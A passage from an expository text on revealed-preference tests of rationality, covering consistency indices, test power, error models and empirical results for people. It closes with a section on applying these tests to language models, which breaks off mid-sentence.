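The sampling method may explain part of this agreement. With 26 observations, Kader's formula implies that a given loop of length three appears in about one order in 217, a loop of length four in one in 3,900, and a loop of length five in one in 72,000. Kader drew about 1,229 orders per household on average, so a given loop of length five or more had little chance of entering the sample. Kader also checked for bias by resampling the orders already drawn, but this cannot detect loops missing from all of those orders.

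The counts by Echenique and colleagues are better evidence that long loops matter little here. Households averaged 3.0 violations of length two, 1.8 of length three and 1.2 of length four. If the counts keep falling with length, longer loops can't change the mean much. They might in other data, and Kader acknowledges that if violations occurred only in very long loops, an accurate estimate would need an impossibly large sample.

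### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of their income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal the consumer could have reached for less. The goal can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. It can't be the bundles themselves either, because the CCEI doesn't measure how much less they could have cost. In his example, a consumer buys two bundles for 1 each. The first would have cost 0.8 on the second occasion, and the second would have cost 0.5 on the first. The CCEI is 0.8, but buying each bundle on the other occasion would have cost 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35 per cent.

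Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the number does have a clear meaning, which concerns the least efficient purchase and not total income. A CCEI of 0.8 means two things:

- Whatever well-behaved utility function the observer tries, there is at least one purchase where the consumer could have reached the same utility for about 20 per cent less.
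- For any limit slightly above 20 per cent, some utility function keeps the possible saving within that limit at every purchase.

Polisson and Quah "do not see any interpretive difficulties" with the index. Echenique had already recommended their wording, which he knew from an earlier version of their paper, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. The phrase "wasting 20 per cent of their income" is wrong on both views, because most of the purchases may have been perfectly efficient.

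Echenique also objects to ranking people by their CCEI. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two selves with different tastes, a Jekyll and a Hyde. Alice's Hyde makes nine of her ten purchases, while Bob's two selves take turns. The prices alternate between two lists. Alice is plainly more consistent, but both shoppers have a CCEI of 0.8 because the same clash between Jekyll and Hyde determines the score in each record.

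Other measures do distinguish Alice from Bob. The Houtman–Maks index is 9/10 for Alice and 5/10 for Bob, and the minimum cost index is 0.10 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob. But Bob's minimum cost index grows as he makes more trips, because the number of clashing pairs rises with the square of the number of trips, while his spending rises only linearly. After thirty trips, his index would be 1.5. The index is therefore not a share of spending in the ordinary sense, and comparing it between records of different lengths is unsafe.

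The measured severity of violations also depends on the prices an agent happens to face. In another of Echenique's examples, Hyde spends 98 per cent of the budget on good 2 and Jekyll spends 98 per cent on good 3. If each shops when the other's favourite is very cheap, the CCEI is about 0.2. If good 1 is the cheap one on Jekyll's trip instead, the record has no violation, even though the two selves' preferences differ just as much.

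The CCEI also has no natural pass mark. Varian suggested 0.95, a familiar number from statistical testing, for what he called "sentimental reasons". Echenique advises researchers to report several measures.

### Perfect scores for inconsistent records

The CCEI can equal 1 even when a record violates GARP. This happens when every forbidden loop contains a tie, because any reduction in e removes the tied arrow. Echenique and colleagues constructed an extreme case, a loop of three purchases with two ties and one large saving. Its CCEI is 1, but by adjusting the prices and quantities they could bring its money pump index as close to 1 as they liked. The minimum cost index is 0 in such cases, because removing a tie costs nothing.

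Chen and colleagues prove that this is not a fault that a better formula could cure. They consider two purchases, each costing 12:

| | Bundle bought | Prices | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | (4, 4) | (2, 1) | 9 |
| Second purchase | (2, 5) | (1, 2) | 12 |

The record violates GARP through one strict revealed preference and one tie. If the consumer had bought slightly less of the first good on the first occasion and spent the money on the second good, that bundle would have cost a little over 12 at the second prices. The tie would then disappear and the record would satisfy GARP, however small the change.

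An index that never jumps must therefore give the original record the same perfect score as its consistent neighbours. So any index that allows for every continuous utility function that increases with quantity must either jump or give some inconsistent records a perfect score. The CCEI and Varian's index never jump, so they sometimes give a perfect score to an inconsistent record. The Houtman–Maks and money pump indices detect every violation but jump. Here the money pump index falls from 3/24, or 0.125, to 0 after the tiny change. The conflict disappears for some narrower classes of utility function, such as the homothetic ones.

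The CCEI errs only in borderline cases. Chen and colleagues show that whenever the CCEI equals 1, an arbitrarily small change to the purchases, with the same prices and spending, would make the record consistent. But a record with twenty borderline loops gets the same perfect score as a record with one. If many people in a study are close to the borderline, the results may depend on which kind of index the researcher chose. Chen and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the kinds.

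### What a money pump measures

An index that averages over loops can get worse when a consumer becomes more consistent. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example in which a record contains four loops, from which a trader could extract 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the mean is 1.5. A slight change to one purchase removes the two loops worth 1, and the mean rises to 2.

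Using only the largest loop avoids this problem but can miss much of the money a trader could extract. Lanier and colleagues describe four purchases with loops worth 4, 5 and 4. The loop worth 5 shares a purchase with each of the other two, which don't overlap with each other, so a trader earns more by exploiting those two for a total of 8.

They propose measuring the most that a trader could extract from the whole record, using each purchase once and never losing money in any round. For Kader's three purchases this comes to 7 out of 35, from the loop 1, 2, 3, 1. The trader can't exploit both shorter loops, because they share purchase 2. Unlike the mean over all loops, this total is quick to compute by linear programming.

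The ban on losing rounds is essential. Suppose a family buys one unit each of two festive foods in an ordinary month, when each costs £1 per unit, and two units of each at Christmas, when each costs £2 per unit. A trader could lose £2 in the first month and gain £4 in the second, for a profit of £2. But the family's choices satisfy GARP, and wanting more festive food at Christmas is hardly irrational. Without the ban, a money pump shows only that the family could have bought the same bundles for less at different times.

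With the ban, the total is zero exactly when the record satisfies GARP. Lanier and colleagues also interpret a positive total, assuming that the consumer's overall utility is the sum of the utilities from each trip and that they may not spend more on any trip than they actually did. Whatever the utility function, the consumer could then have reached the same overall utility while saving at least the amount the trader can extract. For some utility function, that amount is the most they could have saved. Echenique and colleagues' mean has no known interpretation of this kind.

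### Percentages or pounds

The measures above are all fractions, but a researcher could instead report the amount of money lost. Suppose one household spends £400 a month and loses 2 per cent of it through inconsistent choices, while another spends £100 and loses 5 per cent. The first loses £8 and the second £5, so which household looks less rational depends on whether the loss is measured in pounds or as a share of spending.

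The choice between percentages and dollars matters when researchers look for correlations between consistency and traits such as income or education, because richer households tend to spend more. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that switching from percentages to dollars can change the sign of these correlations. The problem was milder in experimental data, presumably because an experimenter can give everyone similar budgets.

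## Telling inconsistency from chance, error and weak tests

If a shopper spends £10 one week and £20 the next at the same prices, her choices cannot violate GARP, because she could not have afforded the second week's basket in the first week. Her consistency is therefore no evidence that she is rational. In a long record, occasional slips can make a violation likely even for a careful shopper. If each purchase independently has a 2 per cent chance of being a slip that creates a violation, she has a 64 per cent chance of failing GARP over 50 purchases and a 98 per cent chance over 200.

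A violation count needs a benchmark. The usual one is the test's *power*, the chance that it would detect violations if the agent followed a specified non-rational rule, such as choosing at random.

### Simulating random choosers

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring power by simulation, using Gary Becker's earlier idea of a consumer who picks any point on the budget line with equal chance. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, gives a recipe that includes Bronars's method as a special case:

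1. Take the prices and the amount spent on each trip from the real record.
2. For each trip, divide the money among the goods at random, with every division equally likely.
3. Divide the money for each good by its price to get a quantity.
4. Test the simulated record for GARP.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of simulated records that fail.

With two goods and two trips, we can calculate the test's power by hand. Suppose a shopper spends £6 on each trip. Apples cost £1 and pears £2 on the first trip, and the prices swap on the second. Her first bundle is affordable on the second trip only if she spent at least two-thirds of her money on pears, the dearer fruit. A random chooser does that a third of the time. Similarly, her second bundle is affordable on the first trip only if she spent at least two-thirds on apples, now the dearer fruit. A violation requires both,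 so the power is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11 per cent.

### Subtracting what chance would achieve

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, warn that a pass may only mean that the conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". They use a measure of *predictive success* due to the economist Reinhard Selten, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. Bronars's simulation provides an estimate of the second share, since it equals 1 minus the power. Here are three imaginary tests:

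| Test | People who pass | Random choosers who pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets that never cross | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The two fruit budgets | 95% | 89% | 0.06 |
| Twenty budgets that cross often | 70% | 5% | 0.65 |

The test with the lowest pass rate gives the strongest support for utility maximisation. A negative figure would mean that real people passed less often than random choosers.

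Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, report the figures needed to calculate predictive success for two experiments. In one, people divided tokens between themselves and a stranger at various exchange rates. 9 per cent of people and 75 per cent of random choosers violated GARP, so predictive success was 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66. In the other, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. 44 per cent of people and 91 per cent of random choosers violated GARP, so predictive success was 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47.

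### Coin-flipping and circular triads

For pairwise choices, the random benchmark is a coin flip for each pair. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of the eight are circular, one in each direction, so on average a quarter of groups of three are circular triads. Five options form ten groups of three, so a coin-flipper will average 2.5 circular triads.

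The woman who chose water over tea had three cycles of three options, slightly more than the average for someone who answers by flipping a coin, although nine of her ten choices fitted a single ranking. Counting how many choices must be dropped to make her answers consistent doesn't distinguish her from chance either. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers about five options, 600 become consistent after dropping at most one choice, so 59 per cent of coin-flippers would do at least as well as she did.

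A perfect ranking of five options is weak evidence of consistent preferences, because someone who chose between each pair by flipping a coin would have a 12 per cent chance of producing one. The chance falls to 2 per cent with six options and 0.2 per cent with seven.

### Better stand-ins for irrational behaviour

Inconsistent people rarely choose at random. They have habits and favourites, and their choices may cluster far from the points where the budgets cross. Andreoni and colleagues point out that random choosers may then produce many violations on budgets that would hardly ever reveal a real person's inconsistency.

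Random choices can also violate GARP less often than real ones. When Echenique and colleagues simulated random shoppers with the budgets of their 494 supermarket households, only three or four violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real households. Predictive success would be about −0.8, yet few people would conclude that the households are less rational than random shoppers. A likely explanation is that a random shopper spreads the money thinly over hundreds of brands and so buys much the same mixture every month, with mainly the total spending changing, as in the £10 and £20 example. Echenique and colleagues draw the more general lesson that there are many ways to be irrational but only one way to be rational.

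Hjertstrand instead randomises only part of each person's spending and leaves the rest as chosen. He applied this to 129 people from the token experiment whose choices satisfied GARP. The test's average power was 74 per cent when all spending was random and 28 per cent when half of it was. He leaves readers to decide how much randomness is reasonable.

Another approach is to resample the choices that people actually made. For each budget, the analyst picks a participant at random and copies their choice, then tests the combined choices for violations. Suppose two people face the fruit budgets, and one always spends 90 per cent of her money on apples while the other always spends 90 per cent of his on pears. Both are consistent, but combining the pear buyer's choice on the first trip with the apple buyer's choice on the second violates GARP, because most of the money goes on the more expensive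 fruit each time. This is one of four equally likely combinations, so the power is 25 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for random choosers.

The choice of benchmark can change which experiment appears more powerful. With uniform random choice as the benchmark, estimated power was 91 per cent for the prize experiment and 75 per cent for the token experiment. With resampling, it was 75 per cent for the prize experiment and 77 per cent for the token experiment.

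Resampling can combine the tastes of people who have nothing in common, so Andreoni and colleagues tried copying choices mainly from participants who had chosen similarly on the other budgets. In the token experiment, the test's power then ranged from 15 to 73 per cent, depending on how similar those participants had to be.

### Making irrationality the hypothesis to reject

Power and predictive success describe a test or a group of people, so they can't show whether a particular person's choices are better than chance. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) designed a test that can. It treats the consumer as irrational unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

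Here, "irrational" means that the consumer picks the proportions of the goods at random, without regard to prices or income. If so, the proportions bought on Monday could just as well have been bought on Friday. The analyst keeps every budget as it was, shuffles the proportions among the trips, and scales each bundle to use the whole budget. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles whose CCEI is at least as high as that of the real record. A low p-value means that few shuffles look as consistent as the real record.

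In an example with nine purchases, the CCEI is 0.984, well above Varian's suggested pass mark of 0.95. Nine purchases can be shuffled into 362,880 orders, and 2.49 per cent of those orders score at least 0.984. An analyst could therefore reject random choice at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level. The real order counts as one of the shuffles, so a test on three purchases cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Fifty purchases have more than 10⁶⁴ orders, so for long records the analyst draws a sample of shuffles.

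A high p-value does not show that someone is irrational. A person who always takes two sugars with each cup of tea is perfectly consistent, but buys the same proportions every time, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1. Short records can also give high p-values to people whose choices are nearly consistent. In simulations with two goods, Cherchye and colleagues generated consumers with a CCEI of at least 0.99. The test rejected random choice at the 5 per cent level for only 22 per cent of them when it used eight purchases, but for all of them when it used 20.

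The supermarket households had a high average CCEI of 0.95, but the test rejected random choice for only 10 per cent of them at the 1 per cent level and 40 per cent at the 10 per cent level.

### Mismeasured prices and quantities

Some violations come from errors in the data. In 1985 Varian proposed a test that assumes the consumer is perfectly rational and the recorded quantities contain random errors. The analyst finds the smallest change to the quantities that would make the record consistent. If the assumption is true, this change cannot be larger than the actual errors, because correcting those errors would also make the record consistent. The analyst therefore rejects rationality if the change is larger than errors would plausibly be.

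Echenique and colleagues apply similar reasoning to prices. Their data contain shelf prices, but some customers paid less by using coupons. If a customer was rational at the true prices, any money pump at the recorded prices must come from errors in those records. Suppose two baskets differ by three units of one good and four of another, and price errors have a standard deviation of 1 cent. The chance that errors alone would produce a money pump above about 12 cents is then less than 5 per cent. Errors could therefore easily explain a pump of 10 cents, but would be unlikely to produce one of 50 cents.

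With the assumed errors set to the spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, no violation was large enough to reject rationality. The result held up fairly well, since the assumed errors had to be a fifth as large before the test rejected rationality for even 5 per cent of the violations. But the test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to the customer on every trip, and by design it rejects too rarely.

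The shuffling test also seldom rejected random choice for these same households. For most of them, the data rule out neither random choice nor rationality with small price errors, so the conclusion depends on which hypothesis the analyst starts with.

Both error tests require the analyst to know or guess the typical size of the errors. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) avoids this by using data on many consumers and assuming only that the errors average out in a specified way. It then tests whether any consistent set of true purchases, combined with such errors, could have produced the recorded ones.

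### Slips

Even if the records are accurate, the person may have pressed the wrong button. In the *tremble model*, the agent has a stable ranking but occasionally picks at random instead of following it.

The smallest number of choices that must be removed to make a record consistent can be used to test whether occasional slips explain its violations, because each slip adds at most one to that number. Suppose someone has a 2 per cent chance of slipping on each of 50 choices. The chance that they slip four or more times is below 2 per cent, so slips at that rate are a poor explanation for a record that needs four removals.

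The slip rate has to be estimated from separate evidence, such as asking the same questions twice. It also has to be low for slips to make sense as an explanation of the inconsistency. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) argue in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* that when slips are frequent, there is no reason to regard them as mistakes. Someone who picks at random every time may be indifferent between the options.

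### Choice that is random by nature

A person's ranking may itself vary from one moment to the next. *Random utility* models describe such a person as drawing a ranking at random before each choice and then following it exactly.

Researchers often summarise repeated choices by taking the option that the person chose more often from each pair. This can create a cycle even when each choice followed one of several transitive rankings. If the three flatmates who voted on breakfast cereal were instead three equally likely moods of one person, each two-to-one vote would become a choice that this person makes two-thirds of the time, and the majority choices would form the same cycle as the votes.

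A different calculation can test whether any mixture of rankings fits. It adds up how often the person chose muesli over oats, oats over cornflakes, and cornflakes over muesli. A ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices, so the frequencies from a mixture of rankings can't total more than 2. The moody person's frequencies total exactly 2. If each were 80 per cent, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture could explain. With few repetitions, the total may exceed 2 by chance, so the analyst also has to allow for sampling error.

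Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalysed two experiments with 26 participants in total and found four participants whose majority choices were intransitive but whose choices still fitted a random utility model. They doubt that fitting such a model makes someone rational, and give the example of a politician who tosses a coin before every speech to decide whether to argue as a Republican or as a socialist. Each speech follows a coherent set of views, but most people would call the politician inconsistent.

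### Reporting a count

A reader needs four things to interpret a violation count:

1. **The rules.** Which axiom did the analyst test, how did it treat ties, and how did the analyst know what was available?
2. **The number of observations.** For purchases, the analyst should also say whether the budgets cross near the bundles that people chose.
3. **The benchmark.** What share of simulated agents did at least as well on the same menus or budgets, and what rule did they follow?
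4. **The uncertainty.** How much does the count change if prices, quantities or single choices vary within their likely error?

For the woman with the five drinks, the report might read: "She made ten pairwise choices, with no ties allowed. Dropping one choice would make the rest consistent. Someone choosing by coin flip would need to drop at most one choice 59 per cent of the time. Had she answered one question differently, the number to drop could have been zero, one or two."

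## What the tests have found in people

Economists have given these tests to schoolchildren, students, Dutch adults and supermarket customers. Most people who make more than about twenty choices contradict themselves at least once. The contradictions are usually small, and their number depends heavily on what people are asked to choose.

### Juice boxes and tokens

In the juice and potato chips experiment, Harbaugh and colleagues tested 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 undergraduates on the same eleven lists. They counted a choice as a violation if it conflicted with any of the others, so nobody could have more than eleven. The seven-year-olds averaged 4.3 violations, the eleven-year-olds 2.1 and the undergraduates 2.0. Simulated random choosers averaged more than eight. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds had no violations, compared with just over 60 per cent of each older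 group. Children who did better at mathematics were slightly more consistent, but with only 37 test scores the difference could easily be due to chance.

The experimenters first tried economics professors and graduate students as the adult comparison group. These participants knew the theory and mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing themselves. Most picked bundles at the ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee a pass, so their near-perfect records showed very little about how much they liked juice.

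Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran the token-sharing experiment from the previous section with 176 economics students. A token might be worth one point to the student and three to the stranger, or the other way round. Most students made eight decisions, and the last group of 34 made eleven. Only 18 of the 176 violated GARP. For 14 of them, a tiny change to their choices would have removed every violation, and only three had a critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) below 0.95. The test was demanding enough to detect random behaviour. With eleven decisions, 95 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP, compared with five of the 34 students.

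Sharing money lends itself to simple rules, which partly explains the high pass rate. Forty students kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 gave every token to whichever person it was worth more to. Anyone who follows one of these rules passes GARP automatically. *For Love or Reward?*, a later experiment on giving, found similar pass rates of 91 per cent when people shared with their parents and 89 per cent with strangers.

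### Longer and harder tests

Pass rates fall sharply when people make more choices about less familiar things. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three possible outcomes. Participants knew that one outcome had a one-in-three chance, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. Only 20 had no violations.

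CCEI scores were very similar in an otherwise identical experiment where people knew that all three outcomes were equally likely, so not knowing the odds was apparently not the problem. Participants did much worse when the test required their choices to fit expected utility theory as well as a stable ranking. Nobody's choices fitted the theory exactly, and only 29 per cent scored above 0.9 on a version of the CCEI that requires it.

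In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, a laboratory study in which people made up to 108 choices, every participant had at least one violation. The median participant had 59, compared with a median of about 4,570 for random choosers, and the median participant's CCEI was still 0.96.

### Cycles between gambles

The best-known evidence that people choose in cycles comes from pairwise choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each gamble after that raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so someone might ignore the chances and take the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first gamble and the last is hard to ignore,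 so the same person might choose the last over the first, which completes a cycle.

Tversky selected eight people who had leaned towards this pattern in a preliminary session and offered them each pair of options 20 times. If the option a person chose more often in each pair counts as their preference, most of them had cyclic preferences. Because Tversky selected participants this way, the result shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

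In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober dispute that cycles in people's choices show cyclic preferences. The cycles might come from changing moods, so they tested whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choice frequencies. One could for nearly all the records they examined, including those of 18 people they tested themselves. On their account, the participants' preferences changed between trials but were transitive in each one.

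The mechanism Tversky suspected does seem to matter elsewhere. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of decision strategies, found that only 40 per cent of people who used a lexicographic strategy, which compares options on the most important attribute first, had transitive preferences. People who accepted any option that was good enough on every attribute were as transitive as those who weighed all attributes together.

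In purchase data, preference cycles rarely occur without two choices that contradict each other directly. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) attributes only 7.7 per cent of violations, on average, to transitivity. The rest all involve such a pair.

### Consistency and wealth in a Dutch panel

Students are an unusual group, so in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts at varying exchange rates. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random and paid out one of its two accounts, each equally likely.

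The Dutch participants' average CCEI was 0.881. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954, even though they made twice as many choices. The median Dutch score was 0.930, but a tenth of the participants scored 0.676 or less (Silverman, 2015). Women, people over 65 or so, people on low incomes and people with less education scored lower on average, by 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

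GARP can miss obvious mistakes here, as it did with the bet on two equally likely outcomes. A person who always puts everything into the left-hand account passes, even when points cost more there. To catch this, Choi and colleagues combined each record with a copy in which the accounts were swapped, which lowered the average CCEI to 0.733.

They then compared the scores with household wealth. Among the 517 households in their main analysis, a one standard deviation higher CCEI for the person who managed the household's money was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. The 2014 published version gives a range of 15 to 19 per cent across specifications. The uncertainty is larger once sampling error is included, since the reported p-value of 0.017 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 33 per cent.

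Choi and colleagues think that a general skill at making decisions produces both the high scores and the wealth. As evidence, they show that the link barely changes when they also adjust for past income, risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. It should have weakened if these differences between people explained it. High scorers were also more likely to own their homes, which has tax advantages in the Netherlands.

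This is still a correlation, since nobody made some people more consistent and then measured their savings. Wealth might improve the scores, because people with investments get practice at dividing money between risky accounts. Adjusting for a trait also removes only the part of its influence that the survey measured. Adjusting for scores on a short test of trick questions weakened the link somewhat, and adjusting for a fuller test of reasoning might weaken it further. The study gives good reason to think that the consistency score helps predict wealth even after accounting for income and education, but not that teaching people to be consistent would make them richer.

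### Shopping records

Shopping records cover real decisions, but the analyst has to reconstruct the prices and budgets. Echenique and colleagues used two years of grocery purchases from a city in the American Midwest, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 households violated GARP, mostly by small amounts. The typical money pump was about 6 per cent of spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213, and only a few households exceeded 10 per cent.

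Changing tastes did not obviously cause the violations. People want more ice cream in summer, so a change in tastes should make summer purchases inconsistent with winter ones. But the average money pump was 1.5 per cent between summer and winter, less than the 2.2 per cent between winter and spring. Price cuts when demand was high may have hidden a real change in tastes.

Dean and Martin studied 977 Denver households that recorded their packaged food and drink purchases from all kinds of shops for 24 months. With the products grouped into drinks, meals and snacks, 31 per cent of households had no violations. The other households' violations were small. The minimum cost index, which measures the cost of removing violations as a share of spending, averaged 0.16 per cent and never exceeded 2.68 per cent.

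But random choice on the same budgets would have cost only 0.45 per cent. The average household was more consistent than 73 per cent of its simulated random counterparts, which is somewhat better than chance. With 38 product categories instead of three, the random shoppers were more consistent than the real ones, as they were in the Midwestern data. Real households bought from only about eight of the 38 categories a month.

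Dean and Martin also pooled the purchases of 30 employed people under 40 who lived alone, as if one person had made them all. Individually, these people were fairly consistent, with an average minimum cost index of 0.11 per cent. Because their tastes differed, the index for their pooled purchases was almost 12 per cent, worse than for random choosers.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between shopping and the laboratory. The researchers recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, who made 22 choices between risky accounts, much like those in the Dutch study. The researchers also had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months.

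| Study | Participants | Choices or periods | No violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbaugh and colleagues, age 7 | 31 | 11 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Harbaugh and colleagues, age 11 | 42 | 11 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Harbaugh and colleagues, undergraduates | 55 | 11 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 176 | 8 or 11 | 90% | 0.998 |
| Choi and colleagues | 1,182 | 25 | — | 0.881 |
| Echenique and colleagues | 494 households | 26 | 20% | 0.976 |
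| Dean and Martin | 977 households | 24 | 31% | 0.99 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, risky choices | 1,055 | 22 | 28% | 0.941 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, supermarket | 1,055 | 24 | 16% | 0.946 |

The tests differ in power, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more rational group.

Findings differ on who is more consistent. Echenique and colleagues found more severe violations among older, poorer and less educated households, much as in the Netherlands. In Denver, education made no difference, and the effect of income disappeared once Dean and Martin allowed for how strictly each household's budgets tested consistency. The Chinese customers' CCEI scores in the risky choices were not significantly related to income or education either.

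### Does the same person score the same again?

If consistency is a trait, people who score well once should score well when they repeat the test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) checked this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. In their own experiments, participants divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend, using a diagram, a slider or a list of options.

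They report *intraclass correlations*, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 would mean that everyone gets the same score each time, and 0 that none of the variation comes from lasting differences. They follow the convention of calling values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate.

| Comparison | CCEI | Houtman–Maks index |
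|---|---|---|
| Same display, same session, 53 people | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Same display, same session, 148 people | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Diagram, five months apart, 97 people | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Different displays, same session | 0.07 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Previously published datasets | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.69 |

If someone scores 0.80 in a group that averages 0.94, and the test's reliability is 0.5, the best guess for their next score is about 0.87, halfway back to the average. Replacing the diagram with a slider makes the first score even less informative.

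Low reliability can come from noisy measurement or from people being much alike. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram can rank a crowd of adults by weight, but not a group of jockeys of similar weight. Nitsch and colleagues think the consistency scores have low reliability because people are much alike. Most participants scored high, and in tests with at least 20 choices each person's score varied little from one measurement to the next. Letting people revise some of their choices should have removed slips, but it didn't make the choices more consistent or the scores more reliable.

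This explanation fits the Dutch panel less well. Scores there varied widely, yet the reliability of the CCEI was only 0.50. Nitsch and colleagues had to calculate that reliability by splitting each person's 25 choices into two halves, and a score based on a dozen choices is noisy. The full score is probably more reliable, which may help explain how it could predict wealth.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

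Chen, Liu and colleagues found no correlation between their customers' scores in the risky choices and in the supermarket. The coefficient was below 0.1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero on all four indices they tried, including the CCEI and the money pump index. Scores on more similar tasks did go together. In a separate experiment with 302 customers, the correlations between CCEI scores were:

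- 0.41 between risky choices and sharing money with a stranger
- 0.31 between risky choices and choosing amounts of ham and tomatoes
- 0.25 between sharing money and choosing food

Within the supermarket, the correlations were weaker. They ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between scores for different food categories, and from 0.11 to 0.19 between scores for different years.

Noise accounts for some of the mismatch between people's laboratory and supermarket scores. If repeated laboratory scores correlate at about 0.5 and repeated supermarket scores at about 0.15, the two kinds of score would correlate at only about 0.27 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.15) even if both measured the same trait. But a study of 1,055 people would almost certainly have detected a correlation that large.

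The way the study measured prices could also have created false cycles, as grouping cheese and milk as dairy did. Each customer's price for meat was the average per kilogram of whatever meat they bought. Chen, Liu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with only pork and leafy vegetables, and again when they used the same monthly prices for everyone.

The results suggest that different things make people consistent in the supermarket and in the experiment. The shuffling test rejected random behaviour for 77 per cent of customers in the experiment but only 23 per cent in the supermarket, and customers who passed in one were no more likely to pass in the other. In the supermarket, customers who shopped more often were more consistent, and tastes appeared to differ between spring and winter, and between discounted and full-price purchases. In the experiment, people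 improved with practice, with their average CCEI rising from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

People's results on the experimental tasks may also correlate because the tasks look alike on the screen. When the two options had similar prices, some people chose near the middle of the list. Of the people who did this in the risk task, 45 per cent also did it in the money-sharing task, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A habit of clicking near the middle can make someone look consistent in both tasks even if they have no general skill at choosing.

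Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that consistency may be several skills rather than one. The evidence so far doesn't show whether this is true or whether supermarket records mostly measure changing circumstances. Either way, violations are common but usually cost little money, and a person's consistency score on one kind of choice only weakly predicts their score on another.

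## What the tests have found in language models

Experimenters can give a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same tests as a shopper. They write a *prompt*, the text the model responds to, with the prices of two goods and a budget, and ask how much of each good to buy. For pairwise choices, they describe two outcomes and ask which is better. They then treat the answers as one agent's choices and look for forbidden loops as before.

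Testing a language model removes some of the usual causes of false cycles, because the prompt lists every option at an exact price and nothing sells out. Researchers can also ask thousands of questions at little cost. But it is less clear who made the choices than it usually is when the subject is a person.

### What counts as one agent

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as a retired teacher. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) credits Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues, with the view that the prompt determines which of many possible characters the model plays. On this view, a model that invests cautiously as a pensioner and recklessly as a gambler has not contradicted itself. Pooling the choices made in both roles could create false cycles, as pooling the flatmates' votes did. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore recommends giving the model one role per batch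 of questions and testing for consistency only within each batch.

Even a role with no content can change a model's answers. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, chose the cheaper of two flights with probability 0.915 when it had no role. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered this to about one half.

Different roles may still share some of the mechanism that produces a model's choices, even when their preferences differ. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a *probe*, a formula that reads preferences from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on choices made without any role, yet it tracked the model's preferences when other prompts shifted them. They could also make an "evil" character choose helpful tasks by altering the activity that the probe reads.

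Rewording a question is different from changing the role. If two prompts describe the same budget to the same character in different words, Andrews counts contradictory answers as a violation. This seems fair as long as the new wording changes nothing a buyer could care about.

Chance also affects the answers. A model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token a score, called a *logit*, and software then draws a token at random, favouring those with high scores. If the only possible answers are A and B, the chance of A is

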